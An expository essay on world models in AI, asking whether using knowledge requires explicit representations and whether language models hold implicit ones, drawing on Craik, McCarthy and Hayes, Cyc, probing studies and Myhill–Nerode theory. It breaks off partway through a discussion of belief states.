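# World models in language models: whether using knowledge requires an explicit model, and whether language models contain implicit ones

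## What is a world model, and when is it explicit or implicit?

A world model is a structure that represents the state of some domain, such as the position on a game board or where things are in a house. In a stronger sense of the term, it also represents how that state changes. The structure may be outside the system that uses it, like a map or a database, or inside it, like mental models, which are presumably in the brain. Quanta Magazine compares an internal model to a computational snow globe, a miniature of the surroundings that a system can use to try out a decision before acting on it.

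Researchers disagree about whether large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain world models. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), describes two positions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network that learns to predict the next word accurately also learns a compressed, usable representation of the world behind the words. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University attributes the models' successes to approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store. A 2022 survey asked researchers in language processing whether some model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense, and their answers split almost evenly. The dispute rests on an older disagreement about whether any system can use knowledge without storing facts as separate pieces that a procedure can read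 and change.

### How a language model works

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The network uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

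The network is trained to predict the next token. A program feeds it real text and compares its probabilities with the token that actually follows. If the network gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. To lower the penalty, the program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern the calculations in every layer. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The procedure has no step specifically for teaching the network about the things the text describes, such as rooms, keys or game boards.

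A network's weights stay fixed after training. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, including the vectors in every layer, so they differ from text to text. If a network has learned the general rule that things in a box move with the box, that rule must be in the weights, whereas any record that a certain key is now in a certain kitchen must be in the activations.

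### The key in the box

"Transformation of knowledge" means producing something from given facts that is not stated in them. For example, if a key is in a box and Ann carries the box to the kitchen, we can infer that the key is in the kitchen. The result may be an inference like this one, an update after a change, an answer in a new form, or a plan, such as how Ann could get the key back to where it started.

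A programmer could hold the story in a small table:

| Thing | Where it is |
|---|---|
| key | box |
| box | kitchen |
| Ann | kitchen |

An explicit world model consists of separate, inspectable parts that a procedure can read and edit. One example is a table that lists where each thing is. To find the key, a procedure looks up "key" and gets "box", looks up "box" and gets "kitchen", and stops because a kitchen is a room. Anyone can check or edit the table line by line. If someone replaces "box" with "drawer" in the key's line, the procedure will look up "drawer" next, and the other lines will stay the same.

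The lecture *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) borrows a similar picture of how sentences work from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics. A listener builds up a graph of objects, their properties and their relations, and each new sentence is an instruction to update the graph. If A gives B to C, the listener updates the graph so that A no longer has B, even if nobody mentions it. The graph leaves out whatever the text has left open, such as the colour of Ann's box. A transformer has no such graph. Andreas points out that training never supplies one and that the network has no place to put it. He asks whether the vectors hold something that serves the same purpose, perhaps only imperfectly.

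Suppose a language model receives Ann's story and gives "kitchen" a high probability. The network reaches the right answer through a great many activations and contains no line for the key. If some of those activations represent the key's location, they are part of an implicit world model, which exists only in the weights and activations. Researchers have to infer such a model by experiment.

The right answer is weak evidence of an implicit world model. The kitchen is the only room in the story, so a network that always names the last room mentioned would also get it right. Such a rule is a heuristic, which works in many cases without computing the full state. If Ann left the key on a shelf in the hall before carrying the box away, and the story mentioned the kitchen last, the heuristic would still give "kitchen", while a correctly updated table would give the hall. Mitchell describes a real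 network that failed in the same way. It classified photographs of skin lesions and did well on pictures like those in its training set, but it was more likely to label a lesion malignant when a ruler lay beside it, because rulers and malignancy tended to appear together in the training pictures.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

The table records where things are but not the rule that contents move with their container, so somebody has to supply that rule when the box moves. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) separates the state from the rule for how it changes, using the notation of control theory. At time *t* the environment is in a state *s*ₜ and an agent takes an action *a*ₜ. The transition dynamics, *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), give the probability of each possible next state. A separate distribution, *p*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ), gives the probability of each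 observation the agent could receive, which may reveal much less than the whole state.

The "state" is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, so someone who knows it can predict what can happen next without knowing how the situation came about. In Ann's story, the state is the arrangement of the key, box and people, the carrying is an action, and the sentences are observations. A network could have one part of a world model without the other. For example, it might represent that the key is in the box but fail to update the key's location when the box moves.

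Zhu's own definition covers both parts. Under it, a world model is any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Andreas, in a blog post that Mitchell summarises, gives a finer scale that orders models by the questions they help a user answer. The lowest is a look-up table of memorised replies, which is useless for any query not already in it. A map of the solar system helps with "which planet is closest to the Sun?" but not with where Mercury and Earth will be relative to each other tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier, which takes a simulator that includes gravity.

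Each of these has a counterpart in Ann's story. A memorised reply to this exact puzzle is a look-up table, and the list of locations above is a map. A device that moves the contents whenever the box moves would be an orrery. With a simulator, one could also work out what happens if the box has a hole in the bottom.

Mitchell sets a requirement near the top of this scale. In her account, human understanding relies on models that are compressed, simulatable and causal. A compressed model replaces a long list of cases with a few regularities. Running a simulatable model forward shows what comes next. A causal model represents what causes what, so it can help answer questions about situations that never occurred. A network that had learned only to keep a table of locations would fail this definition, though it would pass Zhu's. Two people can therefore agree on every experimental result and still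 disagree on whether a network "has a world model", because one uses Zhu's definition and the other uses Mitchell's.

Based on the evidence available when she wrote, Mitchell classed the geometry of word vectors with the maps and the tracking of who does what in a story with the orreries. She knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators inside language models. She also notes that all these comparisons are complicated by the fact that maps and orreries are tools, and a tool needs a user who can read it. Inside a network, the only possible user is the rest of the network, and how any part of it would fill that role is poorly understood.

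### Three senses of "explicit"

People use three different thresholds for calling something "explicit", so the distinction between the explicit table and the implicit activations is less clear than it has seemed so far.

The strictest usage requires a model written out in symbols outside the network, like the table. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design in which a neural language model translates sentences into expressions in a formal "probabilistic language of thought", and the system then reasons over those expressions.

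A looser usage requires only that the fact be *readable*, meaning that a simple, fixed operation can extract it from inside the network. Usually, the operation multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Researchers find the weights by training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a fact such as "the key is in the kitchen". If a weighted sum is enough to extract the fact, they call the representation linear.

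At the loosest threshold, a fact counts as present if it is *recoverable* at all, even with a great deal of further computation. In this sense, "the cube root of 125" contains the number 5, and a list of chess moves contains the final position, because one can work it out by playing through the moves.

Philosophers were debating in the 1980s what makes a representation explicit, and Kirsh (1990) proposed a new answer in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*. Steiner (2005) describes his argument in *Mental Explicitness*. Words on a page seem explicit because each has a definite place and a determinate meaning, keeps that meaning when moved, and can be understood by a competent reader without translation. Kirsh doubted that we should expect representations in a mind to have the same four properties. He gave most weight to availability, or "how quickly information can be accessed" and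 used. Part of his test is that a symbol can be read in constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the size of the problem.

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Suppose a linear probe can read the content of each square from the activations of such a network by computing a weighted sum. This takes as many steps after fifty moves as after five, whereas working out the board from the list of moves takes longer with every move. By Kirsh's standard, the board is therefore readable from the activations but only recoverable from the move list.

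Even if a linear probe can read the board from a network's activations, the world model is still implicit. No unit in the network is reserved for a given square, and nobody could see the position by looking at the activations. To read or edit the board, researchers must first find the right multipliers by experiment, using games whose board positions they already know.

Probing a network doesn't directly test Kirsh's criterion, which concerns how fast the system itself can get at the information, because a probe is not part of the network. The layers of a transformer also work with weighted sums of activations, so a later layer could in principle read what a linear probe can. A successful probe doesn't show that a later layer does so.

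Steiner objects to the criterion on other grounds. He argues that ease of access measures what a system can do, not what is currently in it. Unused knowledge in the connection weights would count as explicit as long as the system could retrieve it, so the criterion would not distinguish accessible knowledge from accessed knowledge. He proposes instead that a fact is explicitly represented at a given moment if a distinct structure with the function of carrying that fact occurs at that moment. The structure may spread over many units and share some of them with other structures, as long as it does not coincide entirely with another.

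This definition suits activations rather well, since a pattern for "the key is in the kitchen" could qualify even if every number in it also contributed to other patterns. But the word "function" makes the definition hard to apply. A probe can show that a pattern occurs whenever the fact holds, but that alone does not establish that the pattern's function in the network is to carry the fact.

### World models that engineers build on purpose

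In robotics and video generation, "world model" usually means a system deliberately trained as one. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), from the company World Labs, divides such systems by function. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at, and a city it generates may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. A simulator outputs a state that people and programs can compute on.

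The words "explicit" and "implicit" also have more than one meaning in this field. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls a world model explicit if it has a separate learned dynamics function that an agent can run forward to predict what its actions would lead to, and implicit if the predictive structure is there without such a function. A neural network with unreadable weights can therefore be explicit in Oh's sense, even though nobody has written out its contents.

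The dispute over language models concerns structures that nobody designs but that may arise inside a network as it learns to predict text or moves. According to Zhu, they could arise because text is full of events, actions and consequences, and predicting the next token sometimes means predicting what an action leads to.

### Is a model present, is it used, must it be explicit?

Discussions of these structures often conflate three questions. The first is whether a world model is present, which in Ann's story means whether any of the network's activations represent the key's location as it processes the story. The second is whether the network uses that model. Suppose an experimenter changed only those activations, so that they represented the hall instead of the kitchen. If the network still answered "kitchen", the key's location would have played no part in the answer, even though a probe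 could find it in the activations.

The remaining question is whether the model must be explicit, meaning written out, or whether activations alone can support everything the table makes possible. A network might hold the key's location in its activations and rely on it for this one answer, yet fail when the story changes, the question comes in another form, or the answer takes several steps.

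## Why would using knowledge require an explicit model?

In Ann's story, a single line of the table can serve any question about the key. Some researchers regard this as a necessity and not just a convenience. They hold that a system can infer from a fact, update it or apply it somewhere new only if it stores facts and their context explicitly. The argument is spread over texts from several decades, and it has four steps:

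1. Nobody can foresee every use that a fact will have.
2. A system must therefore store the fact apart from any particular use.
3. A fact stored in this way does nothing by itself, so general procedures must combine it with its context and with other facts whenever a use comes up.
4. General procedures can work only on facts and contexts that the system represents explicitly.

If all four are right, a system without an explicit world model can't transform knowledge reliably, however well it does on familiar questions.

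It is hard to deny that no one can foresee every use of a fact. The fact that the key is in the box, for example, helps us work out where to look for it, but also whether Ann can lock the front door, why the box rattles, and what a thief who takes the box will get. Someone writing the fact down would be unlikely to list all of these uses. The other steps in the argument are more open to doubt.

### Small-scale models

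In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik began with the ability to predict. An engineer can predict whether a bridge will carry a train without building the bridge. Craik divided this kind of reasoning into three processes. The engineer translates the external situation into words, numbers or other symbols, infers further symbols from them, and translates these back into events, for example by building the bridge to the design.

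Machines can do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys and levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies, so that the total rose and fell as the tide does at a given place. Craik considered it a model because it had a similar "relation-structure" to the tide, meaning that it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered, even though it looked nothing like the sea.

Craik hypothesized that brains contain models of this kind. An animal with a small-scale model of its surroundings and its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose. The model is useful because it can be reused, and running it again takes less effort than sending a train over one bridge after another.

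This supports the idea that a system needs something it can use for many purposes, but gives little support to the idea that it must consist of written facts. Craik called his models symbolic, but he used the word so broadly that it covered the positions of gears and patterns of excitation in nerves. A tide predictor is closer to an orrery than to the table of Ann's things, because it has no line about the Moon's pull that anyone could look up or correct.

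Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, questioned whether a system needs to store facts at all. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he described robots built in layers, each linking sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. No layer kept a central description of the room. Brooks recommended using the world as its own model. If a robot needs to know where a chair is, it can look instead of relying on a stored location that may be out of date.

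This works as long as the relevant facts are in view. Ann can't see a key in a closed box in another room, and nobody can inspect a bridge that hasn't been built yet. Brooks's robots are good evidence that much competent behaviour needs no stored model, but they don't show how to plan or reason about absent things without one.

Attention lets a language model look again at any earlier part of Ann's story, but no single sentence there contains the fact that the key is in the kitchen. The model still has to combine two sentences to infer it.

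### Facts as sentences

The case for written facts, as opposed to Craik's broader models, comes from the logical tradition in artificial intelligence. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) opens by claiming that an intelligent program must have a general representation of the world, which it uses to interpret its inputs. The paper separates facts from their uses by dividing intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world in such a form that the solutions to problems follow from the facts, and a heuristic part, which finds the solutions and decides what to do.

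The "reasoning program" they had in mind could store pictures as arrays of dots and speech as a digitised signal, but it would represent most things as sentences in a formal logic. These would include its goals, its beliefs about how the world behaves and even the descriptions of its own subroutines. It would look for a strategy it could prove would work, and then carry it out.

They were more cautious about whether intelligence *requires* this design. They called it the "best bet" and named two risks: introspection might mislead people into thinking they use facts, and some things might behave intelligently but be organised differently. They also allowed that a computer simulation of natural selection might one day produce an intelligent program that its designers didn't understand, though they thought this dangerous and expected their own approach to succeed sooner. The classic case for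 explicit facts is therefore a case for a research strategy, and it leaves open whether another kind of system could do the same work.

### Truth in a context

Few sentences are true in every context. "McCarthy is at Stanford" may be true if it means that he works there and false if it means that he is on campus today. In a draft titled *Notes on Formalized Contexts*, McCarthy (1986) concluded that a general database of common sense would need a formal notion of context, because no context is absolutely general.

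In *Notes on Formalizing Context*, McCarthy (1993) turned contexts into objects that a program could reason about. He wrote ist(*c*, *p*) for "proposition *p* is true in context *c*". For example, Holmes is a detective with no wife in the Sherlock Holmes stories, but in American legal history he is a Supreme Court Justice who had one wife.

A program also needs rules for carrying a sentence from one context to another, changing it where necessary. McCarthy called this "lifting" and worked through an example with toy blocks. A small theory contains the rule that if *x* is on *y*, then *x* is above *y*. The theory has no notion of time, which keeps it simple. Another program deals with situations that change, and it has the fact on(A, B, S₀), meaning that block A is on block B in situation S₀. It can use the simple theory like this:

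1. A lifting rule turns on(A, B, S₀) into ist(*c*₁(S₀), on(A, B)), where *c*₁(S₀) is the context belonging to situation S₀.
2. The program enters that context, where it can just write on(A, B).
3. Another lifting rule makes everything in the simple theory true in *c*₁(S₀), so the program applies the theory's rule and gets above(A, B).
4. The program leaves the context and lifts the result back out as above(A, B, S₀).

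The program has applied a timeless rule to a changing world, although nobody wrote a version of the rule that mentions situations. This shows what "combining a fact with its context" could mean in practice. McCarthy also had commercial uses in mind. General Electric and the US Air Force might each have a database of jet-engine prices, based on different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. To compare the prices, a program would need a third context in which it could state what each price includes.

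The most ambitious aim was to let a program drop an assumption built into its own language. For example, the relations "on" and "above" presuppose gravity. People imagined weightlessness long before anyone had been in space, but they found it difficult. Jules Verne wrongly thought that travellers to the Moon would feel a pull towards the Earth until some point on the way, and then suddenly a pull towards the Moon. McCarthy's notation provides an outer context in which a program could relax such an assumption, but he left open when and how it should do this.

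Using knowledge does seem to require sensitivity to context, but it doesn't follow that a system must have its context written down. McCarthy didn't think it could be, at least not in full. He described the context of a conversation as "rich", meaning that nobody could list everything the speakers take for granted. When a surgeon says "Scalpel", for example, it may mean "Please give me the number 3 scalpel", but most of what gives it that meaning is unstated. McCarthy's program would have a name for the conversation's context and some statements about it, but the rest of the context would have to come from somewhere else.

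### What stays the same when something changes?

Separate facts also have to be kept up to date, and McCarthy and Hayes had trouble with this in a small example. A program has to prove that if one person looks up another's telephone number and dials it, the two will be in conversation. Looking up the number produces a new situation, and the program's axioms didn't imply that the caller still had a telephone or that the other person was still at home. McCarthy and Hayes could complete the proof only after adding a statement that looking up a number doesn't change these facts.

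They named this the frame problem. With *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, a programmer might have to write *mn* such statements. For a household with 100 possible actions and 1,000 changeable facts, that could mean 100,000 statements, most of them needed only to specify that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

Ann's table avoids a small part of the problem. The key's line contains "box", so a program that moves the box from the hall to the kitchen has to change only the box's line to update the key's room too. If the table listed a room for every object, the program would also have to change the key's line. McCarthy and Hayes suggested a more general remedy, in which the description of an action lists only what changes and the program assumes that everything else stays the same, just as assigning a value to one variable in a computer program leaves the others unchanged. Logicians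 later found compact ways to do this. Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution gives each changeable fact a single axiom covering everything that can change it.

Exceptions are more troublesome. The page with the number might be missing, the telephone company might have misprinted it, or the person being called might suddenly fall ill. A programmer can exclude many such cases and still easily think of another. McCarthy and Hayes proposed that the program should conclude that the call will *probably* succeed, because such calls normally do, unless it has information suggesting otherwise. They warned that the idea was very tentative.

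*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* notes that there is a philosophical frame problem as well as this technical one. Philosophers usually take it to be about relevance, or how a mind can tell which of its beliefs a new event affects without going through them all. A thermostat doesn't have this problem, because its designer has already decided what matters. A system that keeps its facts apart from their uses has to work out what is relevant every time. People manage to do this somehow, and any equally flexible system would have to, so the problem doesn't refute explicit representation. But having the right facts in the right notation leaves much of it unsolved.

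### Forty years of writing down common sense

The Cyc project, led by the computer scientist Doug Lenat, is the most determined attempt to build an explicit world model of everyday life. After about four decades and 2,000 person-years of work, Lenat described its results in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. The paper reports that the company Cycorp had entered tens of millions of assertions by hand.

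The staff found many of these by looking at what ordinary writers expect their readers to know. In a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers understand that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", they understand that it refers to the barn. A member of staff would note that horses have heads and barns don't, then try to generalise, for instance to the rules that animals have heads and that anything with a head normally has only one. Cyc allows exceptions to nearly all its rules, and exceptions to the exceptions.

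Generalising saved a lot of work. Recording that moose aren't mice, and doing the same for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take around a hundred million entries. The team instead gave Cyc the biological classification and one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Separate storage is attractive partly because it lets Cyc answer questions that nobody had in mind when entering the facts. For example, Cyc can use facts about people and thumbs to work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had.

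Lenat and Marcus illustrate the reasoning by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The rules include that daughters are children, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that the accomplishments of people we love make us happy, and that we smile when something makes us happy. A logic program can assume that the person is not smiling and combine the rules until it reaches a contradiction. Because each rule is true only by default, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Anyone who doubts it can inspect every step, and Cyc can give the source of every rule it used.

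Cyc implements McCarthy's idea with about 10,000 named contexts. It can name several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context, but there are none in the real-world context. Here too, most of the context remains unwritten. Lenat and Marcus point out that nobody will ever state the position of each blade of grass at the scene of a car accident.

A general theorem prover could in principle answer any question that follows from Cyc's sentences, but reasoning in such an expressive logic takes far too long. The team therefore wrote specialised reasoners, 20 by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One deals with relations that form chains, such as physical location. It works out all the chains in advance and stores the results, so it can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.

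Lenat reports in a footnote that Cyc's general theorem prover, which was used as a last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

Cyc poses a problem for the claim that general procedures put stored facts to use, because its fully general procedure turned out to be useless in practice. Cyc relies on reasoners that each suit a certain kind of question, often with their own redundant copies of the facts in a more convenient form. These reasoners are still far more general than a list of memorised answers, since the one for chains can handle any relation that forms them. The stored sentences matter too, because people write, check and correct knowledge in that form. But even the team most committed to using a uniform store of sentences and a uniform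 way of reasoning over them found that this was not enough.

*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls the results "rather unimpressive" for the resources that went into the project. Lenat and Marcus are more positive, as one would expect, since Lenat led Cyc and Marcus is sympathetic to its aims. They give examples but no controlled comparison with other systems. They concede that Cyc often lacks the knowledge it needs and that it handles English less well than chatbots do. They propose combining Cyc with language models. For example, a language model could draft new assertions for Cyc, and Cyc could check a language model's claims. People would need to supervise the drafting. When the team used GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language, the result looked plausible at first, but it had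 the *date* touching the object.

### Who applies the rules?

Even a complete and consistent set of written facts needs something to apply it. Lewis Carroll illustrated this in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C: if A and B are true, then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. He would need yet another premise, that if A, B and C are true, then Z must be true, and so on forever. Adding premises never gets him to the conclusion, because at some point he has to infer it, and inferring a conclusion is different from accepting another premise.

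The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first. People can consult a rule well or badly, since they may pick the wrong rule or misapply the right one. If consulting a rule well required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing *how* to do something doesn't reduce to knowing *that* certain things are true.

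Suppose we add a line to Ann's table stating that the contents of a box move with the box. The line has no effect until some procedure applies it to the key. We could also write instructions for the procedure, but then something would have to follow them. In a computer, this regress ends with the circuits, which carry out operations without reading a description of how to do so. Cyc's reasoners end the regress in the same way.

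So the regress is an objection to the idea that all knowledge could be explicit, not to explicit world models as such. Every explicit model depends on a user whose skill is not another entry in the model. If some of the work happens without written rules, we need a reason to think that the rest couldn't happen that way too. Craik had already sketched how it might. He suggested that if one pattern of excitation in the brain stands for A = B, another for B = C and another for A ≠ C, they can't all stay active together. The patterns would clash physically, so the brain would need no sentence forbidding the inconsistency.

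Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, made a related point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). We can recognise a friend's face among a thousand others but usually can't tell anyone how we do it. He called this kind of knowledge tacit.

The defenders of explicit representation largely agree. McCarthy and Hayes also use a face as an example of something ordinary language can't express. Lenat and Marcus doubt whether English can convey what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. They also report that when Cyc reasoned too slowly on a new problem, the team would ask human experts how they avoided such cumbersome reasoning, and the answers often led to a new specialised reasoner. The experts had been using efficient methods that nobody, perhaps including themselves, had written down. Polanyi's point is strongest for perception and skill, and weaker for knowledge that is easy to put into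 words, such as the location of a key. But it means that a person's ability to use knowledge is poor evidence that the knowledge is stored as sentences.

### The case against language models

The idea that a machine might become intelligent by predicting sequences is much older than language models. McCarthy and Hayes objected to it in 1969, arguing that our knowledge of the world doesn't let us predict exact sequences of experience. A football fan may expect a tired team to start fumbling but can't predict every flicker of light and shadow. A machine that received experience as one undifferentiated sequence would first have to encode it in terms such as "tired" and "fumble". They thought this was harder than any task that researchers working on sequence prediction were prepared to attempt.

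The objection is weaker against a network trained on text, because people have already done much of the encoding. Match reports, for example, describe the game in terms of tired teams and dropped passes. Whether the network also represents the match itself is a separate question that requires experiments.

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system could never learn meaning from text alone. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. In their best-known argument, a thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical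 patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that in similar exchanges. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here because it can't connect the words to real things. They also gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a language model of the time, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

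That reply is weak evidence about what prediction can achieve, since much stronger models have followed and chatbots now routinely give sensible advice in emergencies. The octopus argument also has less to do with explicit representation than it may seem. If the octopus wrote everything it had learned in a database with one line per fact, it still wouldn't know which object on the beach was a coconut. Conversely, someone who has never seen a key can work out where Ann's key is from the relations between the key, the box and the rooms. Craik required a model to have a similar relation-structure to the thing it models, and text might supply much of that structure even if Bender and Koller are right that it can't supply meaning in their sense.

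Marcus's criticism is closer to the four-step argument. He and Lenat attribute the failures of language models to poor handling of knowledge, reasoning and world models. In one of their examples, ChatGPT said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, but when asked whether Romeo dies during the play, it replied that there was no way to know. The fact was available for one question and not for the other, as a defender of separate storage would predict. In a 2025 essay, Marcus made a similar point about chess, where language models could state the rules and still make illegal moves. These failures are real, but they come from particular models, and a later model may get the same question right. They also don't show the cause. A network might fail because it has no model of the situation, has a wrong one, or has a good one that it doesn't use for that particular question.

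Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, also thinks that language models lack what intelligence requires, but he doesn't want to write the missing part in logic. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* reports that he and the philosopher Jacob Browning claimed that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence. LeCun set out an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He asks how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when a self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn to slow down in a bend. He answers that people already have a model of how objects move, so they can foresee that the car will skid if they take the bend too fast.

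In his design, the world model is a separate module. A perception module estimates the current state, and an "actor" module proposes a series of actions. The world model predicts the states that would result, and a cost module computes how bad they would be. The actor then adjusts the proposal to reduce the predicted cost and carries out the first action. A configurator module sets up the world model for the task at hand. LeCun suggests that people and animals may have a single configurable world model, so that what they learn in one task is available in others.

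The engine would meet the demand for knowledge that a system can reuse and adapt to its context. But it would be a trained neural network whose predictions are patterns of numbers in an abstract space, not sentences. LeCun favors this design because training depends on making small adjustments that reduce an error, which he considers hard to reconcile with symbolic logic. The engine would be explicit in Oh's sense, but nobody could read or edit it as they could Ann's table.

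### Does the structure have to be written in symbols?

LeCun's proposal is only a design, so it can't show that a learned model will work as well as he hopes, but it does show that someone can accept almost the whole argument without accepting its last step. The last step is the claim that general procedures can work only on what a system represents explicitly, which is true or doubtful depending on what "explicitly" means.

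If "explicitly" means quickly accessible, as it roughly does for Kirsh, the step is reasonable, but a pattern of activations could then count as explicit, just as a line in a table could. If it means written out in separate symbols that people can inspect, the step needs further support, which neither Craik nor McCarthy and Hayes provide. Cyc shows that such symbols can support flexible inference in some cases, but not that flexible inference requires them.

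Symbols are desirable for other reasons. Lenat and Marcus put explanation first on their list of what a trustworthy system should offer, and in medicine it matters whether a doctor can trace a conclusion to its sources. Writing a model out may also improve a system's answers, and researchers can measure whether it does. Neither reason implies that a system without written facts cannot use its knowledge.

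The argument does establish that using knowledge requires structure that a system can reuse for different purposes and adjust to the context. If Ann moves the key to a drawer, this should affect the system's answers about where to look, whether she can lock the door and what the thief gets. Some theorems address whether a system must have such structure to succeed at prediction or action. A language model that had this structure in its activations would meet the need even if it contained no written facts.

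## Must a good predictor or agent contain a model of its world?

Ilya Sutskever argued for world models in language models in a 2023 podcast interview, saying that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. For example, people could tell endless stories about Ann's key, and the only way to predict the right room in all of them seems to be to keep track of the key. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes Sutskever's remark and calls this type of intuition natural but not formal. Several theorems make the idea precise, some for systems that predict and others for systems that act.

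### A walker on a line

A walker starts in the middle of a line with three positions: left, middle and right. At each step it moves one place left (L) or right (R), but it can't step off either end. A predictor receives only the moves so far and has to output exactly the moves that could come next.

In the late 1950s, the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out when such a predictor may treat two histories alike. They counted two histories as equivalent if the rules allow exactly the same continuations after both, however long the continuations are. The walker is back in the middle after LR and also after RL, so these two are equivalent. L and R are not, because a second L is legal only after R. The legal histories fall into three classes:

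| Class | Some histories in it | Legal next move | Legal next two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | L, LRL, RLL | R | RL, RR |
| Middle | no moves yet, LR, RL | L or R | LR, RL |
| Right | R, RLR, LRR | L | LL, LR |

If two histories are in different classes, some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other. A predictor that treats the two histories alike will get that continuation wrong after one of them. It can safely merge histories in the same class, because the same continuations are legal after each.

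The predictor can also work out the new class from the old one and the latest move. For example, adding R to any history in the left class gives a history in the middle class. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that the smallest machine that can follow the legal sequences, reading one move at a time, has one state for each class. It may need an extra state for illegal sequences, such as LL. This machine is defined by the legal sequences alone, but three of its states match the three positions one to one. It has a world model in the stronger sense, with both a state and a rule for changing it.

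But a system can predict perfectly without merging equivalent histories, as long as it keeps histories from different classes apart. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

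A table for the walker would have separate entries for LR and RL, with nothing to connect them. It would also be enormous, because there are over a million legal histories of 40 moves, all ending in the middle. Limited memory therefore gives a system a good reason to merge histories, but predicting correctly doesn't require it.

### Predictions that are merely good

Language models don't predict perfectly, and the argument weakens quickly once we allow mistakes. Suppose the line has 101 positions and the walker chooses at random between the legal moves. In the long run, it spends only one step in a hundred at an end. A predictor that always gives L and R a probability of one half each has no information about where the walker is, yet its average −log *p* penalty is only about 1 per cent above the lowest possible.

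Some confusions between positions don't cause errors immediately. On a line with four positions, the walker can move either way from both inner positions. But the left inner position is one step from the left end, and the right inner position is two steps from it. A predictor that confuses them will be right about the next move but may be wrong about the one after that.

Two Othello boards can likewise have the same legal moves now and different ones later. A network that confuses them can be penalized only in games where the legal moves later differ. Even then, it may still predict correctly, because a transformer can attend to the whole list of moves again and find the right answer in another way. Researchers have since used the Myhill–Nerode classes to build tests that check for such confusions directly.

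### When the state is uncertain

The walker's moves determine its position, but text often doesn't determine the state of its source. The best predictor then needs a belief state, a probability for each state the source might be in. One source that Shai and colleagues use repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each place in the cycle a probability of one third.

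Suppose the reader sees a 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely as the random digit to be the source, because the random digit is a 1 only half the time. The reader should therefore give a probability of two thirds to the random digit coming next and one third to the fixed 0. In general, the reader multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that it would produce the observed digit, moves each result to the state that follows, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

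After "01", the reader knows that the next digit is the random one. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 1 is one half in both cases, but the belief states are different. The digit after next must be a 0 in the first case but could be either in the second, so the reader has to distinguish the two states to keep making the best predictions.

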